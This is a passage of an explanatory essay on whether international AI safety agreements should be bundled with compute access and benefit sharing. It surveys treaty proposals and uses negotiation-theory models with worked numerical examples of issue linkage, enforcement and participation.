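# Should AI safety agreements be bundled with compute access and benefit sharing?

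## What would be tied to what, and who wants it?

Since 2023, researchers have drafted many international agreements on advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Most of the drafts concern safety, meaning what companies and states may build, who checks it, and what happens when a system looks dangerous. Some also offer chips, access to AI models or a share of the proceeds from AI to countries that accept limits on dangerous AI development or help enforce them. Scholars of negotiation call this issue linkage, which means making the outcome on one issue depend on the outcome on another. The drafters differ over whether to use it, though few argue the point directly.

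### The promises

A frontier safety commitment is a promise by a state or a company about how it will develop, test, secure or limit the most capable AI systems. Most existing commitments are voluntary and come from companies. According to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), developers have made joint commitments on safety assessments, capability thresholds (levels of dangerous ability that call for extra precautions), release decisions and risk mitigation. The newest large example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the US president and the heads of six AI and chip companies signed on September 29, 2026. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the accord calls for each company to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended), keep an internal team that makes sure the monitoring works, bring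 in an independent outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The same paper notes that the audits are limited because they address how much effort a lab puts into safety but not how fast it develops AI.

International limits on speed or scale exist so far only in drafts. These usually set a threshold for training computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a chip performs. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, found suggested thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. The lowest came from Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, who wanted a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. A threshold need not be permanent. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers a case in which the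 NATO members and China agree to a ceiling and raise it once a certain condition is met.

The most important signatories to any such ceiling are the frontier states, which host developers of the most capable models. At present these are mainly the United States and China. Recipient states are those that would get compute, model access or money under an agreement.

### Why compute can buy anything

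Compute means the chips and data centres on which developers train and run AI systems. More compute has generally produced more capable models, and the amount used in training has grown very fast. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimated that training GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship of 2023, took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, ten thousand times as much as GPT-2 and already above every threshold in that range. He thought training compute could grow another ten-thousandfold by 2030, using a data centre with tens of millions of top-end chips drawing 5 gigawatts. On those trends, only the richest companies and states could pay for a frontier training run.

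However high its price, compute is a useful bargaining counter only if someone can withhold it, and a few firms can. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe 2024) found that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made 90 percent of advanced AI chips, and that the Dutch firm ASML was the only company able to produce the extreme ultraviolet lithography tools needed to make them. The United States and its democratic allies together contributed more than 90 percent of the supply chain's value. Belfield compares this with the nuclear trade, where each dual-use good on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. Many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three. Chips can also be counted, large clusters of them are hard to hide, and cloud providers can cut off customers who rent computing power.

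This leverage could fade, because China is trying to build its own chip industry and better algorithms let a country do more with the chips it has. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold every year. A country that cannot train a dangerous model under an export ban today may be able to in a few years with the chips it already owns.

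### What recipients would get

Benefit sharing means giving other countries AI resources, access to AI systems or part of the financial proceeds. This three-way division comes from *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute.

Resources are the inputs to AI development: compute, trained people, data, and knowledge of how to train models. States could pool compute and grant access to it, much as European countries pooled money for particle physics at CERN, or they could subsidise cloud services for developers in poorer countries. Sharing resources suits governments that want to build their own systems. It is also the form of sharing that frontier states are most likely to resist, because it may help competitors or people with bad intentions. Some researchers also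 worry that it would make AI races worse. A single resource may do little good without the others, since a country that receives chips gains very little if it has no engineers to use them.

Sharing access leaves development where it is and lets more people use the results, through applications, through an interface that connects local software to a model on the developer's machines, or through models that anyone can download. Subsidies, export credit and regional pricing can make access more affordable. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, which was at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries. Access is usually the safer thing for a frontier state to share. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommended that the US government help other countries obtain useful AI applications, partly to reduce their demand for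 their own frontier compute (CNAS, 2025). A government that wanted a national data centre might see those applications as a poor substitute.

Money is the most flexible form of benefit sharing, since the recipient can spend it on anything. Under the proposed Windfall Clause, an AI company would commit in advance to give away part of its profits above a very high threshold, perhaps a tangible fraction of world output. Governments could also tax AI profits and raise their aid budgets, or a common fund could hold shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends internationally. But companies' duties to their shareholders weigh against giving profits away, and in 2023 only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN target of giving 0.7 percent of national income in aid.

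Some of these would be stronger incentives than others. A promise of AI access would persuade only a government that would otherwise go without, and in January 2025 ChatGPT was available in all but seven UN member states. Dennis and colleagues list redundancy among the main problems with benefit sharing, because the market may provide the benefits anyway and prices are falling. Advanced chips are harder to get in large quantities, which is presumably why so many of the proposals rely on them.

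Dennis and colleagues also distinguish between motives for benefit sharing: growth in poorer countries, technological self-determination (a country's ability to develop and regulate technology on its own terms), and geopolitical aims, including wider adoption of safety standards. Only the geopolitical motive gives a reason to attach conditions, and conditions are hard to reconcile with self-determination. Much of the disagreement between the four positions below comes from these different motives.

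### One package

A package deal is an agreement that the parties must accept or reject as a whole. Trade negotiators use a strict version called the single undertaking, in which nothing is agreed until everything is agreed.

O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (July 2024) is the clearest AI example. Members would make three commitments. First, they would hold any frontier system developed or deployed on their territory to common safety standards, narrowly aimed at global catastrophes. Second, the members that stand to gain most from frontier AI would fund benefits for the others, especially those in the Global South. Recipients could choose among cheap access to models, help in adapting them, computing capacity to run them, training, and cash. Third, members would coordinate to keep high-risk AI away from non-members, mainly through export controls on chips and cloud computing.

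O'Keefe says explicitly that the parts of his proposal depend on one another. The benefits compensate states for the burden of regulating AI and policing exports, while the export controls stop outsiders from undercutting those who comply. A member that broke the rules would risk being expelled and losing access to frontier hardware and software. He wants recipient governments to shape the benefit terms from the start, partly because China may offer technology with fewer conditions. He also warns that a recipient of generous benefits might leave the agreement and keep its chips and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The United States and its democratic allies would form the core, and he leaves China's membership open. He concedes, though, that if China succeeds in building its own chip industry, the scheme would be seriously weaker without China as a member.

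In *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025) propose a similar combination from the recipients' perspective. Their framework combines redistribution of economic gains, technology transfer with training, and non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities. They also ask what countries of the Global Majority (roughly, the world outside the rich West) would need to have in place to use it.

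### A club with conditions

Conditional access is compute or model access that a state receives only while it keeps stated commitments. A club that offers such access differs from a package mostly in timing. A package needs everyone to agree to everything at the start, whereas a club can begin with a few members, set its terms, and let other countries decide later whether to accept them. O'Keefe's scheme would be signed as a package and then operate as a club. Several of these plans borrow from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which offered peaceful nuclear technology to states that agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons.

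The earliest of them is in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, August 2023), which proposed an International AI Organization that would certify whole countries on whether they regulate AI to an agreed standard. Certified countries would refuse imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to export chips to them. To qualify, a country might have to license training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, the firms that carry them out, and data centres with more than about 1,000 high-end chips.

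Under this plan, a complying state mainly keeps the trade it already has. Trager and colleagues want the organization, or a sister body, to spread safe AI technology, and they propose monitoring firms as a service to poorer states, but the main incentive to comply is the threat of losing a market. As an option, they suggest certifying a country only if it writes the trade restrictions into its own law. Countries normally have to make a political effort to punish a rule-breaker, and each hopes another will do it. Under this rule, the punishment would happen by default unless a country made the effort to stop it. Trager and colleagues admit that a core group would need more political will to launch this stronger version, and that the exit of one large market could set off a cascade.

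In September 2024, Belfield proposed a condition on only one good, state-of-the-art AI chips. Under his Secure Chips Agreement, the countries that produce these chips would sell them only to countries whose regulation of frontier AI had been certified by an International AI Agency. The agency would promote research, access and benefit sharing, and would also develop safeguards and monitor compliance with them. The chip agreement would start with a registry that gives every chip a unique number, then add custody records and random audits, and finally security features on the chips themselves. It would be used to enforce the agency's safeguards only after these steps were complete. The United States and its allies would also run a joint project for frontier training, which would include agreements with adversaries in its last phase.

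Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit, ask for far more restraint than anyone else in this group. Their draft agreement of November 2025 would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a quarter of the compute used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, and require approval for runs above 10²² FLOP. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. The United States and China would form the initial Executive Council, each with a veto.

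The inducements appear mostly in a companion post by MIRI's governance team. A country that joined could use the coalition's computing clusters, under supervision, for socially beneficial applications, and would receive technical assistance and, if it is poor, help with costs. The founding powers would carry much of the early expense of monitoring. In return, the new member would halt dangerous AI development and open its own clusters to verification. Countries that stayed out would get no advanced chips or chipmaking equipment and would face import bans on their AI services, then sanctions, and in the extreme case sabotage of prohibited projects. These terms are for latecomers, and the United States and China would be offered no such inducements to stop. Scher and colleagues expect both governments to stop out of fear of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every cognitive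 task, but concede that as of mid-2025 neither feared it enough.

Milder forms of conditional access don't require a treaty. An article from the Carnegie Endowment (2025), another Washington think tank, urged the US government to use chips as leverage for deals with geopolitical swing states. The US need not ask for safety commitments in return.

### Separate tracks

Negotiators on separate tracks work on safety and benefits at the same time, and neither track waits for the other. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, gave the two jobs to different bodies. A governance organization would set safety standards and perhaps monitor compliance, while a Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership of governments and companies, would help underserved societies get cutting-edge systems. They mention, more speculatively, that access to these systems might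 draw states into a safety regime, but neither body depends on this.

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty that Scholefield and colleagues recommend belongs here too, despite its name, because the condition concerns risk. Developers who wanted to exceed a compute threshold would submit to audits of their models, information security and governance, and an international network of government AI safety institutes could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. Frontier developers, and the governments behind them, would give up some control, and everyone would be safer. Scholefield and colleagues discuss incentives for joining as one of five supporting processes, alongside auditing and verification, but they put global inequality outside the scope of their paper.

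One argument for negotiating safety separately is that some cooperation needs no inducement. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) argues that rival countries and companies have an interest in sharing certain safety research, just as Boeing and Airbus collaborate on aviation safety while competing for customers. If so, tying that research to a dispute over chips would only invite holdouts, parties that withhold consent on one issue to extract a concession on another. Willing parties could instead sign a plurilateral agreement, which binds some members of a larger body and usually covers one subject. A cap on training would be harder to agree on than shared research, because it is closer to a limit on how good an aircraft Boeing and Airbus may build, which they have never had to negotiate.

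### Sharing without conditions

The case for unconditional sharing usually starts from development. According to Dennis and colleagues, the UN's AI Advisory Body advocates benefit sharing on grounds of sustainable development and self-determination, neither of which is a reason to demand anything back. They suggest that interested governments and institutions start immediately on low-risk forms, such as digital infrastructure and applications for the UN's development goals, while discussion of more ambitious schemes continues. The Windfall Clause is also unconditional, since the people who receive the money promise nothing.

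Another objection is to attaching conditions at all. A recipient required to use one provider's cloud, or to give up developing competing models, might end up less able to build its own technology than before. Dennis and colleagues fear that powerful states could use the arrangement to coerce weaker ones.

Hardly anyone in this camp wants to drop safeguards altogether. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) calls for technology transfer to developing countries, modelled on provisions in an existing trade treaty, but says the flows should be "controlled". A cloud provider can likewise check that a subsidised customer is not training a high-risk model. Such a check limits how the recipient uses the compute, whereas the conditions in a package or a club also cover how the recipient's government regulates its whole AI industry and whom it trades with.

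### What has become of the proposals

No government has put any of these treaties or agencies into effect. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), international compute proposals, including those of Belfield, Scholefield and Ho, were still at the conceptual or early negotiation stage in April 2026. The paper also finds that they rely on technology that is not ready, such as on-chip meters that record how much computing a chip has done and cryptographic proof that a training run followed the rules. In 2023, Trager and colleagues had hoped that states would settle the structure of a certification regime within six months of a global summit. Several summits since then have instead produced declarations, scientific reports and voluntary commitments.

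A few parts of these proposals already exist. Belfield expected his proposed agency to grow out of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which still operates, though its new name replaces "safety" with "measurement, evaluation and science". The United Nations now has a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which Dennis and colleagues had suggested as a possible venue for talks on benefit sharing.

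### Passing and constraining

Two separate tests apply to all these designs. The first is whether enough governments accept the agreement for it to come into force. The second is whether it then constrains the actors whose restraint matters, which at the frontier are a handful of companies and the states that host them.

An agreement can have many signatories and little effect on frontier AI development. If a hundred recipient states accepted a cap on training runs that none of them could afford, in exchange for cloud credits, nothing would change at the frontier. A pact between the United States and China alone might slow the most dangerous work considerably, at least for a while. Scher and colleagues roughly estimate that if the United States paused by itself, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere,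 the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years. Reaching critical mass, the share of relevant activity that an agreement must cover before it is worth bringing into force, therefore depends much more on which states sign than on how many do.

In nearly all of these proposals, the frontier states and their allies provide the compute and money. These offers can persuade other countries to show restraint or to help with export controls and inspections. The frontier states need another reason to restrain themselves, perhaps fear of the technology, as MIRI hopes, or concessions from each other.

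## How can tying two issues together make or break an agreement?

A government that would lose by signing a safety agreement may sign it anyway if the agreement also gives it chips. In *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, Tollison and Willett (1979) used the economics of exchange to argue that countries with different priorities can trade concessions across issues, much as they trade goods, and so complete agreements that would fail if negotiated separately. Linkage had a poor reputation at the time, and most of the well-known proposals seemed to Tollison and Willett to be attempts by governments to use a veto on one issue as leverage on another.

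Sebenius (1983) argues in *Negotiation arithmetic* that adding an issue to a negotiation can produce gains for everyone, or one-sided gains for whoever has more power. It can also shrink the range of deals that all parties would accept, sometimes to nothing. Removing an issue can have any of these effects too.

*Linking Trade Policy to Non-Trade Issues* (Conconi, 2018) surveys the formal models economists have since built of issue linkage, using three categories from the economist Giovanni Maggi. In negotiation linkage, governments negotiate two issues together. In enforcement linkage, they punish a violation on one issue with sanctions on the other. In participation linkage, they threaten sanctions on one issue to make states join an agreement on another. An AI agreement could have one of these without the others. For example, two governments might negotiate chip access and safety rules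 together without agreeing to cut off chips if someone broke the safety rules. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" has all three, since members accept all its terms together, risk expulsion if they cheat, and keep advanced hardware from outsiders.

### Trading concessions

In a hypothetical negotiation, a frontier state and a recipient state each score an agreement by how much better or worse off it leaves them than no agreement. A safety agreement is worth +6 to the frontier state, which worries about dangerous development abroad, and −2 to the recipient, which would have to regulate its industry and police its exports. A compute agreement is worth −3 to the frontier state, which gives up scarce chips, and +5 to the recipient. If they negotiate the agreements separately, the recipient refuses the first and the frontier state refuses the second, so both states score 0. If they negotiate the two together,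 the frontier state gets 6 − 3 = 3 and the recipient gets −2 + 5 = 3, so both sign.

The frontier state could also pay the recipient 3 in cash to sign the safety agreement alone, and both would gain. Chips are the better payment here because they are worth more to the recipient than they cost the frontier state. Suppose instead that they cost the frontier state 5 and were worth only 3 to the recipient. Each would still gain 1 from the package, so it would pass, but a cash payment of 3 would leave the recipient just as well off and the frontier state 2 better off. A package can therefore pass even when part of it costs more than it is worth. Conconi notes that governments rarely pay each other directly in such deals, which is one reason they trade across issues.

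Linking two issues can benefit both governments even when each issue would pass alone. Suppose two deals each produce a gain for the governments to divide, and each government prefers a different deal, valuing the whole gain from that deal at 3 and the whole gain from the other at 1. If they are equally patient and bargain over each deal separately, they will tend to split each gain evenly, so each government gets 1.5 + 0.5 = 2. If they negotiate the deals together, each can give up its share of the deal it values less in return for the whole gain from the one it prefers, so each gets 3. If each government valued the two deals equally, they would have nothing to trade, and linking wouldn't help.

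The order of negotiation also matters. Suppose the governments settle one deal and put it into effect before negotiating the other. The government whose favourite comes first can take all of it, because its partner is in a hurry to reach the second deal. It then has nothing left to lose by waiting, so it also gets half of the second deal, for a total of 3.5. The partner gets 1.5, less than it would have got from two separate negotiations held at the same time. By this logic, a recipient should want compute settled first and a frontier state should want safety settled first, and either should prefer a joint negotiation to having its favourite issue come second. "Unlinked" negotiations can therefore be either sequential or simultaneous, and the separate tracks that Ho and colleagues and others favour are simultaneous.

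Conconi describes a similar dispute over the order of negotiations in the economist Brian Copeland's model of trade and climate talks. Countries that export pollution-intensive goods want a binding free-trade deal before any talks on pollution. Free trade commits them to pollute more, so they can demand more in return for polluting less. Importers want to negotiate both at once. A country that had a binding contract for a large supply of chips before safety talks began would be in much the same position as the exporters.

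Tying two issues together can harm countries outside the agreement. Conconi describes a model by Nuno Limão, another trade economist, in which a large country offers a small one lower tariffs in return for better labour or environmental standards. The offer is worth more if the large country's tariffs on everyone else are high, so the large country has a reason to raise them. A frontier state that offered chips in return for safety commitments would likewise have a reason to keep its export controls tight, because access to chips is worth less if anyone can buy them.

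### Vetoes and holdouts

The two-state example works because both states gain overall. That is harder to arrange with more parties. For example, a third state might find the safety agreement mildly attractive, as the other two do, but it might also be a chip-producing ally of the frontier state that doesn't want its technology to spread any further.

| | Frontier state | Recipient | Ally |
|---|---|---|---|
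| Safety alone | +6 | +1 | +1 |
| Compute access | −3 | +5 | −4 |
| Package | +3 | +6 | −3 |

A safety-only agreement passes unanimously. When the negotiators add compute, the ally is 3 worse off than with no agreement and vetoes the package. The recipient could win the ally's consent by compensating it, since the package is worth 6 to the recipient and the ally needs only a little more than 3. But the three states together gain 8 from safety alone and only 6 from the package, so adding compute would still leave them collectively worse off.

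Adding compute to the talks also changes the recipient's incentives. It would sign a safety-only agreement for a gain of 1, but once the talks include compute, it can refuse to sign anything until it gets chips. Refusing risks the gain of 1 for a chance at 6, which is a reasonable bet if the recipient thinks there is better than a one-in-six chance that the others will give in. The frontier state would rather give in and keep 3 than have no agreement, but the ally would not. The talks can therefore end with no safety agreement, even though all three governments preferred one to nothing.

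A recipient state may hold up a safety agreement in good faith because it believes a fair agreement includes compute. This can happen without a formal package, since a government can always stall on one track because of grievances on another. A single undertaking makes stalling much easier, though, because under that rule a state can withhold its signature on safety until the compute text is ready and still be following procedure.

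A frontier state that never wants to share compute has a good reason to keep the subject off the agenda. In separate negotiations, it can stall on compute forever without holding up safety. In a joint negotiation, stalling on compute also stalls safety, so the other side no longer believes it will keep refusing. If only the frontier state and the recipient are negotiating, linking would cut the frontier state's gain from 6 to 3 and raise the recipient's from 1 to 6. An expected loss on compute doesn't by itself justify refusing to discuss it. In the first example, the frontier state lost 3 on compute and still did better by linking. Refusing makes sense if the loss is very large, or if the other side would have signed the safety agreement anyway.

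The damage one unhappy party can do depends on the decision rule. By majority vote, the three-state package would pass two to one. Under unanimity, each extra issue gives every state another reason to say no, and the odds of agreement fall quickly as the number of states grows. The World Trade Organization (WTO) has more than 160 members. If each of 160 governments independently had a 99 percent chance of finding a package acceptable, the chance that all of them would accept it would be about 20 percent. Critics often blame the failure of the Doha Round of trade talks on the difficulty of getting every member to accept a single package. A smaller group can go ahead without the objector, but only if it doesn't need that state. Here the ally makes chips, so the other two probably need it.

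### Pooling punishments

No court can make a powerful state keep its word, so economists ask whether an international agreement is self-enforcing, meaning that each party does better by complying than by cheating. Suppose a state can gain *g* by cheating this year. Its partners notice and stop cooperating for good, and from next year the state loses *v*, the annual value of the agreement. If it weights next year's payoffs by a fraction δ, those of the year after by δ², and so on, its total loss is δv + δ²v + δ³v + …, which adds up to [δ/(1 − δ)]·v. The state complies if

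g ≤ [δ/(1 − δ)]·v.

With δ = 0.8, the multiplier is 4, so an agreement holds only if the gain from cheating is no more than four times the annual value of cooperation. Suppose a safety agreement offers a large gain from cheating (g = 10) and a modest annual value (v = 2), while a compute agreement, which a recipient might break by reselling chips, has g = 4 and v = 3. If the two are pooled, violating either ends both. A state that cheats will then cheat on both at once, since it will lose both anyway, so the gains from cheating add up along with the losses.

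| | Gain from cheating | Future loss | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety alone | 10 | 8 | No |
| Compute alone | 4 | 12 | Yes |
| Safety and compute pooled | 14 | 20 | Yes |
| Compute alone, more tempting to break | 11 | 12 | Yes |
| Safety pooled with this compute agreement | 21 | 20 | No |

In the third row, pooling makes the safety agreement hold because the punishment for breaking the compute agreement is larger than it needs to be. A state that broke the compute agreement would gain 4 and lose 12, which leaves a surplus of 8. Spagnolo (2001), in *Issue Linkage, Credible Delegation, and Policy Cooperation*, calls this surplus "slack enforcing power". If the state gained 11 instead, the surplus would be only 1, too little to cover the safety agreement's shortfall of 2. Pooling would then make both agreements fail, even though the compute agreement would have held by itself.

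In that last case, governments that were free to choose would keep the two agreements separate. Spagnolo therefore concludes that rules against linkage only do harm in his model, because they prevent helpful linkage and governments can already decline the harmful kind. Pooling two identical agreements also gains nothing, a result Conconi traces to Bernheim and Whinston's 1990 study of companies that collude in several markets. With two copies of the safety agreement, a government would gain 20 from cheating and lose 16 in the future, so the pair would fail just as one does.

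Pooling may also have greater downsides than the example suggests. The compute agreement had unused slack, but governments may already have made each agreement as ambitious as its punishments can support. Limão (2002) found in *Trade Policy, Cross-border Externalities and Lobbies* that, in that case, linking two independent issues only moves enforcement from one to the other. Countries get stricter environmental standards but higher tariffs, or the reverse. Even if each country gains overall, the people who lose from the weaker agreement may organise against the linkage.

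The sums above assume that payoffs add up, so that the gain from cheating on both agreements equals the sum of the gains from cheating on each, and the loss if both end equals the sum of the separate losses. Limão and Spagnolo both find that pooling can create new enforcement power when cheating on both issues at once is worth less than the two separate gains combined. In Limão's model, this requires pollution that crosses borders, governments that care a good deal about it, and fairly weak lobbies for import protection. He doubts that poorer countries would meet these conditions if they put little weight on the pollution.

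Compute and safety could easily fail the assumption in the other direction, because a state would use chips to break a limit on training. If the chips it received raised its gain from cheating on safety from 10 to 17, the pooled agreement that held in the third row would fail, because the gain from cheating on both agreements would be 21 and the future loss only 20. Slow detection would also weaken the pooled agreement. The formula assumes that partners notice cheating within a year. If they took two years, a state that cheated on both agreements would gain 14 each year, or about 25 in total after discounting the second year, and its future loss would shrink from 20 to 16.

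Governments do punish violations on one issue by withdrawing cooperation on another. Limão mentions that Ecuador won WTO permission to ignore its intellectual-property obligations towards the European Union in retaliation for the EU's trade policy on bananas. Such punishment works better if the punished party values what it would lose. A state that receives chips under an agreement would be hurt by losing them. A frontier state that cheated on safety would lose little if the agreement ended, because it was supplying the chips, unless it was also getting something it wanted in return.

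### Rewards that outsiders cannot share

An agreement can benefit every country and still attract few members. If other countries prevent an AI catastrophe, a country that did nothing to help is just as safe, so each would rather let the others bear the burden. Economists call this kind of benefit a public good, and they call countries that enjoy it without contributing free riders. Participation linkage tries to prevent free-riding by tying the public good to a club good, a benefit that members can keep from outsiders.

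Carraro and Marchiori's *Endogenous strategic issue linkage in international negotiations* models a climate agreement linked to cooperation on research and development. In the model, identical countries first vote on whether to link the two agreements, then decide which to sign, and finally set their policies. A linked agreement is stable when no member gains more by free-riding on the climate part than it loses by giving up the shared research.

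Suppose, with made-up numbers, that ten similar states could join an AI safety agreement. A state gains more by leaving a larger agreement, because free-riders benefit more from it. If the gain from leaving is the number of members minus 3, the agreement settles at three members on its own. Now suppose that a compute club is worth 4 more to a member than to an outsider, so all ten states would join it if it stood alone. If states must join both or neither, a member stays as long as the gain from leaving the safety agreement is no more than 4, so the joint agreement settles at seven members. That is four more than the safety agreement would have alone, and three fewer than the club would have. Carraro and Marchiori prove more generally that the linked agreement is never larger than the club would have been by itself.

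That loss explains why states might vote against linking the issues even when linkage would work. Carraro and Marchiori assume that the vote must be unanimous and that governments are cautious, each voting for linkage only if its worst outcome with linkage is better than its best outcome without it. In most cases the deciding vote belongs to a state that would otherwise free-ride on safety and still get its compute. For that state, the extra safety from a larger agreement must outweigh the cost of complying plus whatever it loses because the club is smaller. The loss from a smaller club can be small, or even a gain, because members of a small research club have an edge over outsiders that disappears once everyone joins. Linkage is easier to adopt when a majority vote is enough or when the benefit is easy to withhold. Chips are much easier to withhold than downloadable models, which outsiders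 get anyway.

Because the countries in the model are identical, it makes no difference which seven join. In an agreement on frontier AI, it would.

Denying outsiders a benefit also works only if the agreement has enough members. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, studied agreements whose members put tariffs on every country that doesn't help supply the public good. In a simplified example, complying costs a state 4.5 and each member can impose a loss of 1 on each outsider. A state then joins only if there are at least five other members, so everyone joining is a stable outcome, and so is nobody joining. Barrett and Dannenberg find that if outsiders can retaliate, linkage at best creates these two stable outcomes and at worst achieves nothing. They criticise the economist William Nordhaus's influential proposal for a "climate club"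 because it assumes that outsiders have promised not to retaliate, a promise they would have little reason to keep.

A treaty can avoid the problem by taking effect only once enough states have signed to pass the tipping point. Barrett and Dannenberg tested this in a laboratory game. Players attempted linkage less often when it needed enough votes to pass the tipping point than when any single player could impose it on the group, but their attempts were more likely to succeed. Groups did better overall under the voting rule.

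### Permission to link and a duty to link

In nearly all the examples so far, linkage does harm when states have to accept both issues or neither. *Issue Linkage and Issue Tie-in in Multilateral Negotiations* (Conconi and Perroni, 2001) distinguishes "linkage", the freedom to make agreements that cover several issues, from "tie-in", a rule that forbids agreements on only one. A tie-in rule removes some of the ways a state can desert a global agreement, but also some of the ways the other states can respond.

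The model has three identical countries that trade with each other and share one atmosphere. A global agreement on both trade and pollution is stable if no country would do better by leaving. In the four worked cases, stability depends largely on how much the countries rely on trade, and therefore how much exclusion hurts, and on whether the other two would keep controlling pollution by themselves if one left.

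| Dependence on trade | Would the remaining two keep controlling pollution? | Stable without tie-in? | Stable with tie-in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Yes | No | Yes |
| High | No | Yes | Yes |
| Low | No | Yes | No |
| Low | Yes | No | No |

In the top row, the tie-in holds the global agreement together, as its supporters hope. The agreement is worth 0.722 to each country. Without the rule, a country can quit the pollution part, stay in the trade part and get 0.742. The other two don't respond by giving up pollution control, because they would only hurt themselves. With the rule, a country that quits the pollution part must also leave the trade part and gets 0.642, so it stays.

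The third row shows how a tie-in can destroy an agreement. Each country gets 0.907 from the global agreement, but trade matters so little that a country which leaves both the trade and pollution agreements gets 0.923. The other two are left with 0.866 each. Without the tie-in, they would drop pollution control and keep trading freely with each other, which would give them 0.868 each and cut the deserter's payoff to 0.859. Knowing this, no country would desert. But the tie-in rule forbids an agreement on trade alone. The two would have to give up both agreements and get only 0.863 each, so they accept the desertion instead, and the global agreement collapses.

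Conconi and Perroni also tested 190 combinations of trade dependence and environmental damage. The tie-in made a difference in 37 percent of them, about 70 cases. It saved an agreement in nine-tenths of those cases and broke one that would otherwise have held in the rest. That is a better record than critics of packages might expect, but the 190 combinations are assumptions and are weak evidence of how often each situation arises in practice. The results also depend on how countries bargain. Under two other bargaining rules they tried, the tie-in no longer made any difference in the top-row case.

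They conclude that tying suits problems that are small compared with the trade at stake, and that for a problem as large as climate change it is more likely to get in the way. The comparison with AI is loose, since their countries are identical and the parties to an AI agreement would differ greatly. Still, a typical recipient resembles a country that depends heavily on trade, because access to chips matters a lot to it and a limit on frontier training would barely affect it, as it wasn't going to do any. Tying should help with such a country or make no difference. A frontier state with its own chips is nearer the bottom two rows, where tying is useless or harmful.

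### Hidden information and slow talks

The models so far assume that governments know what an agreement will be worth to them. Long, Richardson and Stähler (2019), in *Issue linkage versus Ringfencing in Trade Agreements*, asked what happens if governments find out only after signing. In their model, a country can always leave an agreement, but it can't leave just half of a pooled one. They give the example of Brexit, where Britain arguably wanted to keep free trade in goods with the EU but drop the free movement of workers.

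Suppose two countries sign two agreements. Each agreement is worth either +10 or −8 to a country, with even odds, and only that country learns which. Partners can't pay a disappointed member to stay, because then every member would claim to be disappointed. If the agreements are separate, a country leaves any that goes badly for it. Each agreement survives only if it goes well for both countries, which happens a quarter of the time, so the two together are worth 5 to each country on average. If the agreements are pooled, a country must stay in both or leave both, and it stays as long as at least one goes well, since 10 − 8 is still positive. The pooled agreement survives 56 percent of the time, but it is worth only 4.5 to each country on average, because countries stay in agreements that are bad for them. If the bad result were −4 instead, the pooled agreement would be worth 6, compared with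 5 for separate agreements.

Pooling two issues is better for the members only when good news on either issue outweighs bad news on the other, and when the bad news isn't too bad. Long and colleagues show that pooling works best when the two issues are about equally likely to go well. It is a mistake to tie an agreement that will probably succeed to one that probably won't.

These averages count only what the members get. A safety agreement also protects countries that never signed it, and for them a pact that survives 56 percent of the time may be much better than one that survives 25 percent of the time, even if its members are unhappy with it. However, the model assumes that the two issues go well or badly independently. If they tend to go wrong together, pooling is less attractive, since neither can make up for the other. *The scope of international agreements* (Vaaßen 2022) added shocks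 that hit both countries at once and found that these also weaken the case for linkage. A sudden jump in AI capabilities could hit both issues and every country at once, by making chips more valuable and promises of restraint harder to keep.

Finally, joint negotiations take more work. Vaaßen describes Horn and Mavroidis's argument that linking issues multiplies the possibilities negotiators must consider. If two countries face four combinations of policies on trade and another four on the environment, negotiators have eight to examine in separate talks but sixteen in joint talks, because every trade outcome can go with every environmental one. With a third issue of the same size, the figures are twelve and sixty-four. Specialists on one subject also have to bargain with people who know only the other, and chip export officials and model evaluators have little in common. Conconi thinks this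 extra work helps explain why countries link issues more often in regional agreements than in global ones. According to Vaaßen, Maggi accepted that linking issues might add work in this way but wanted evidence that it does.

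## Do linked negotiations succeed more often?

In theory, linking issues can make an agreement possible or cause it to fail. Political scientists have studied the effects of linkage in farm trade, military alliances and climate talks, and most found that it helped at least some of the time. Raw success rates are weak evidence of these effects, though, because governments choose which negotiations to link.

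### When governments choose to link

Suppose half of all negotiations are easy and half are hard. Without linkage, 80 percent of the easy ones and 20 percent of the hard ones succeed. Linkage raises the success rate of both kinds by 10 percentage points. A researcher who simply compares linked talks with unlinked ones will overestimate this effect if governments mostly linked easy negotiations, and underestimate it if they mostly linked hard ones.

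| Governments link | Success when linked | Success when unlinked | Apparent effect | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the easy talks | 90% | 20% | +70 points | +10 points |
| Only the hard talks | 30% | 80% | −50 points | +10 points |

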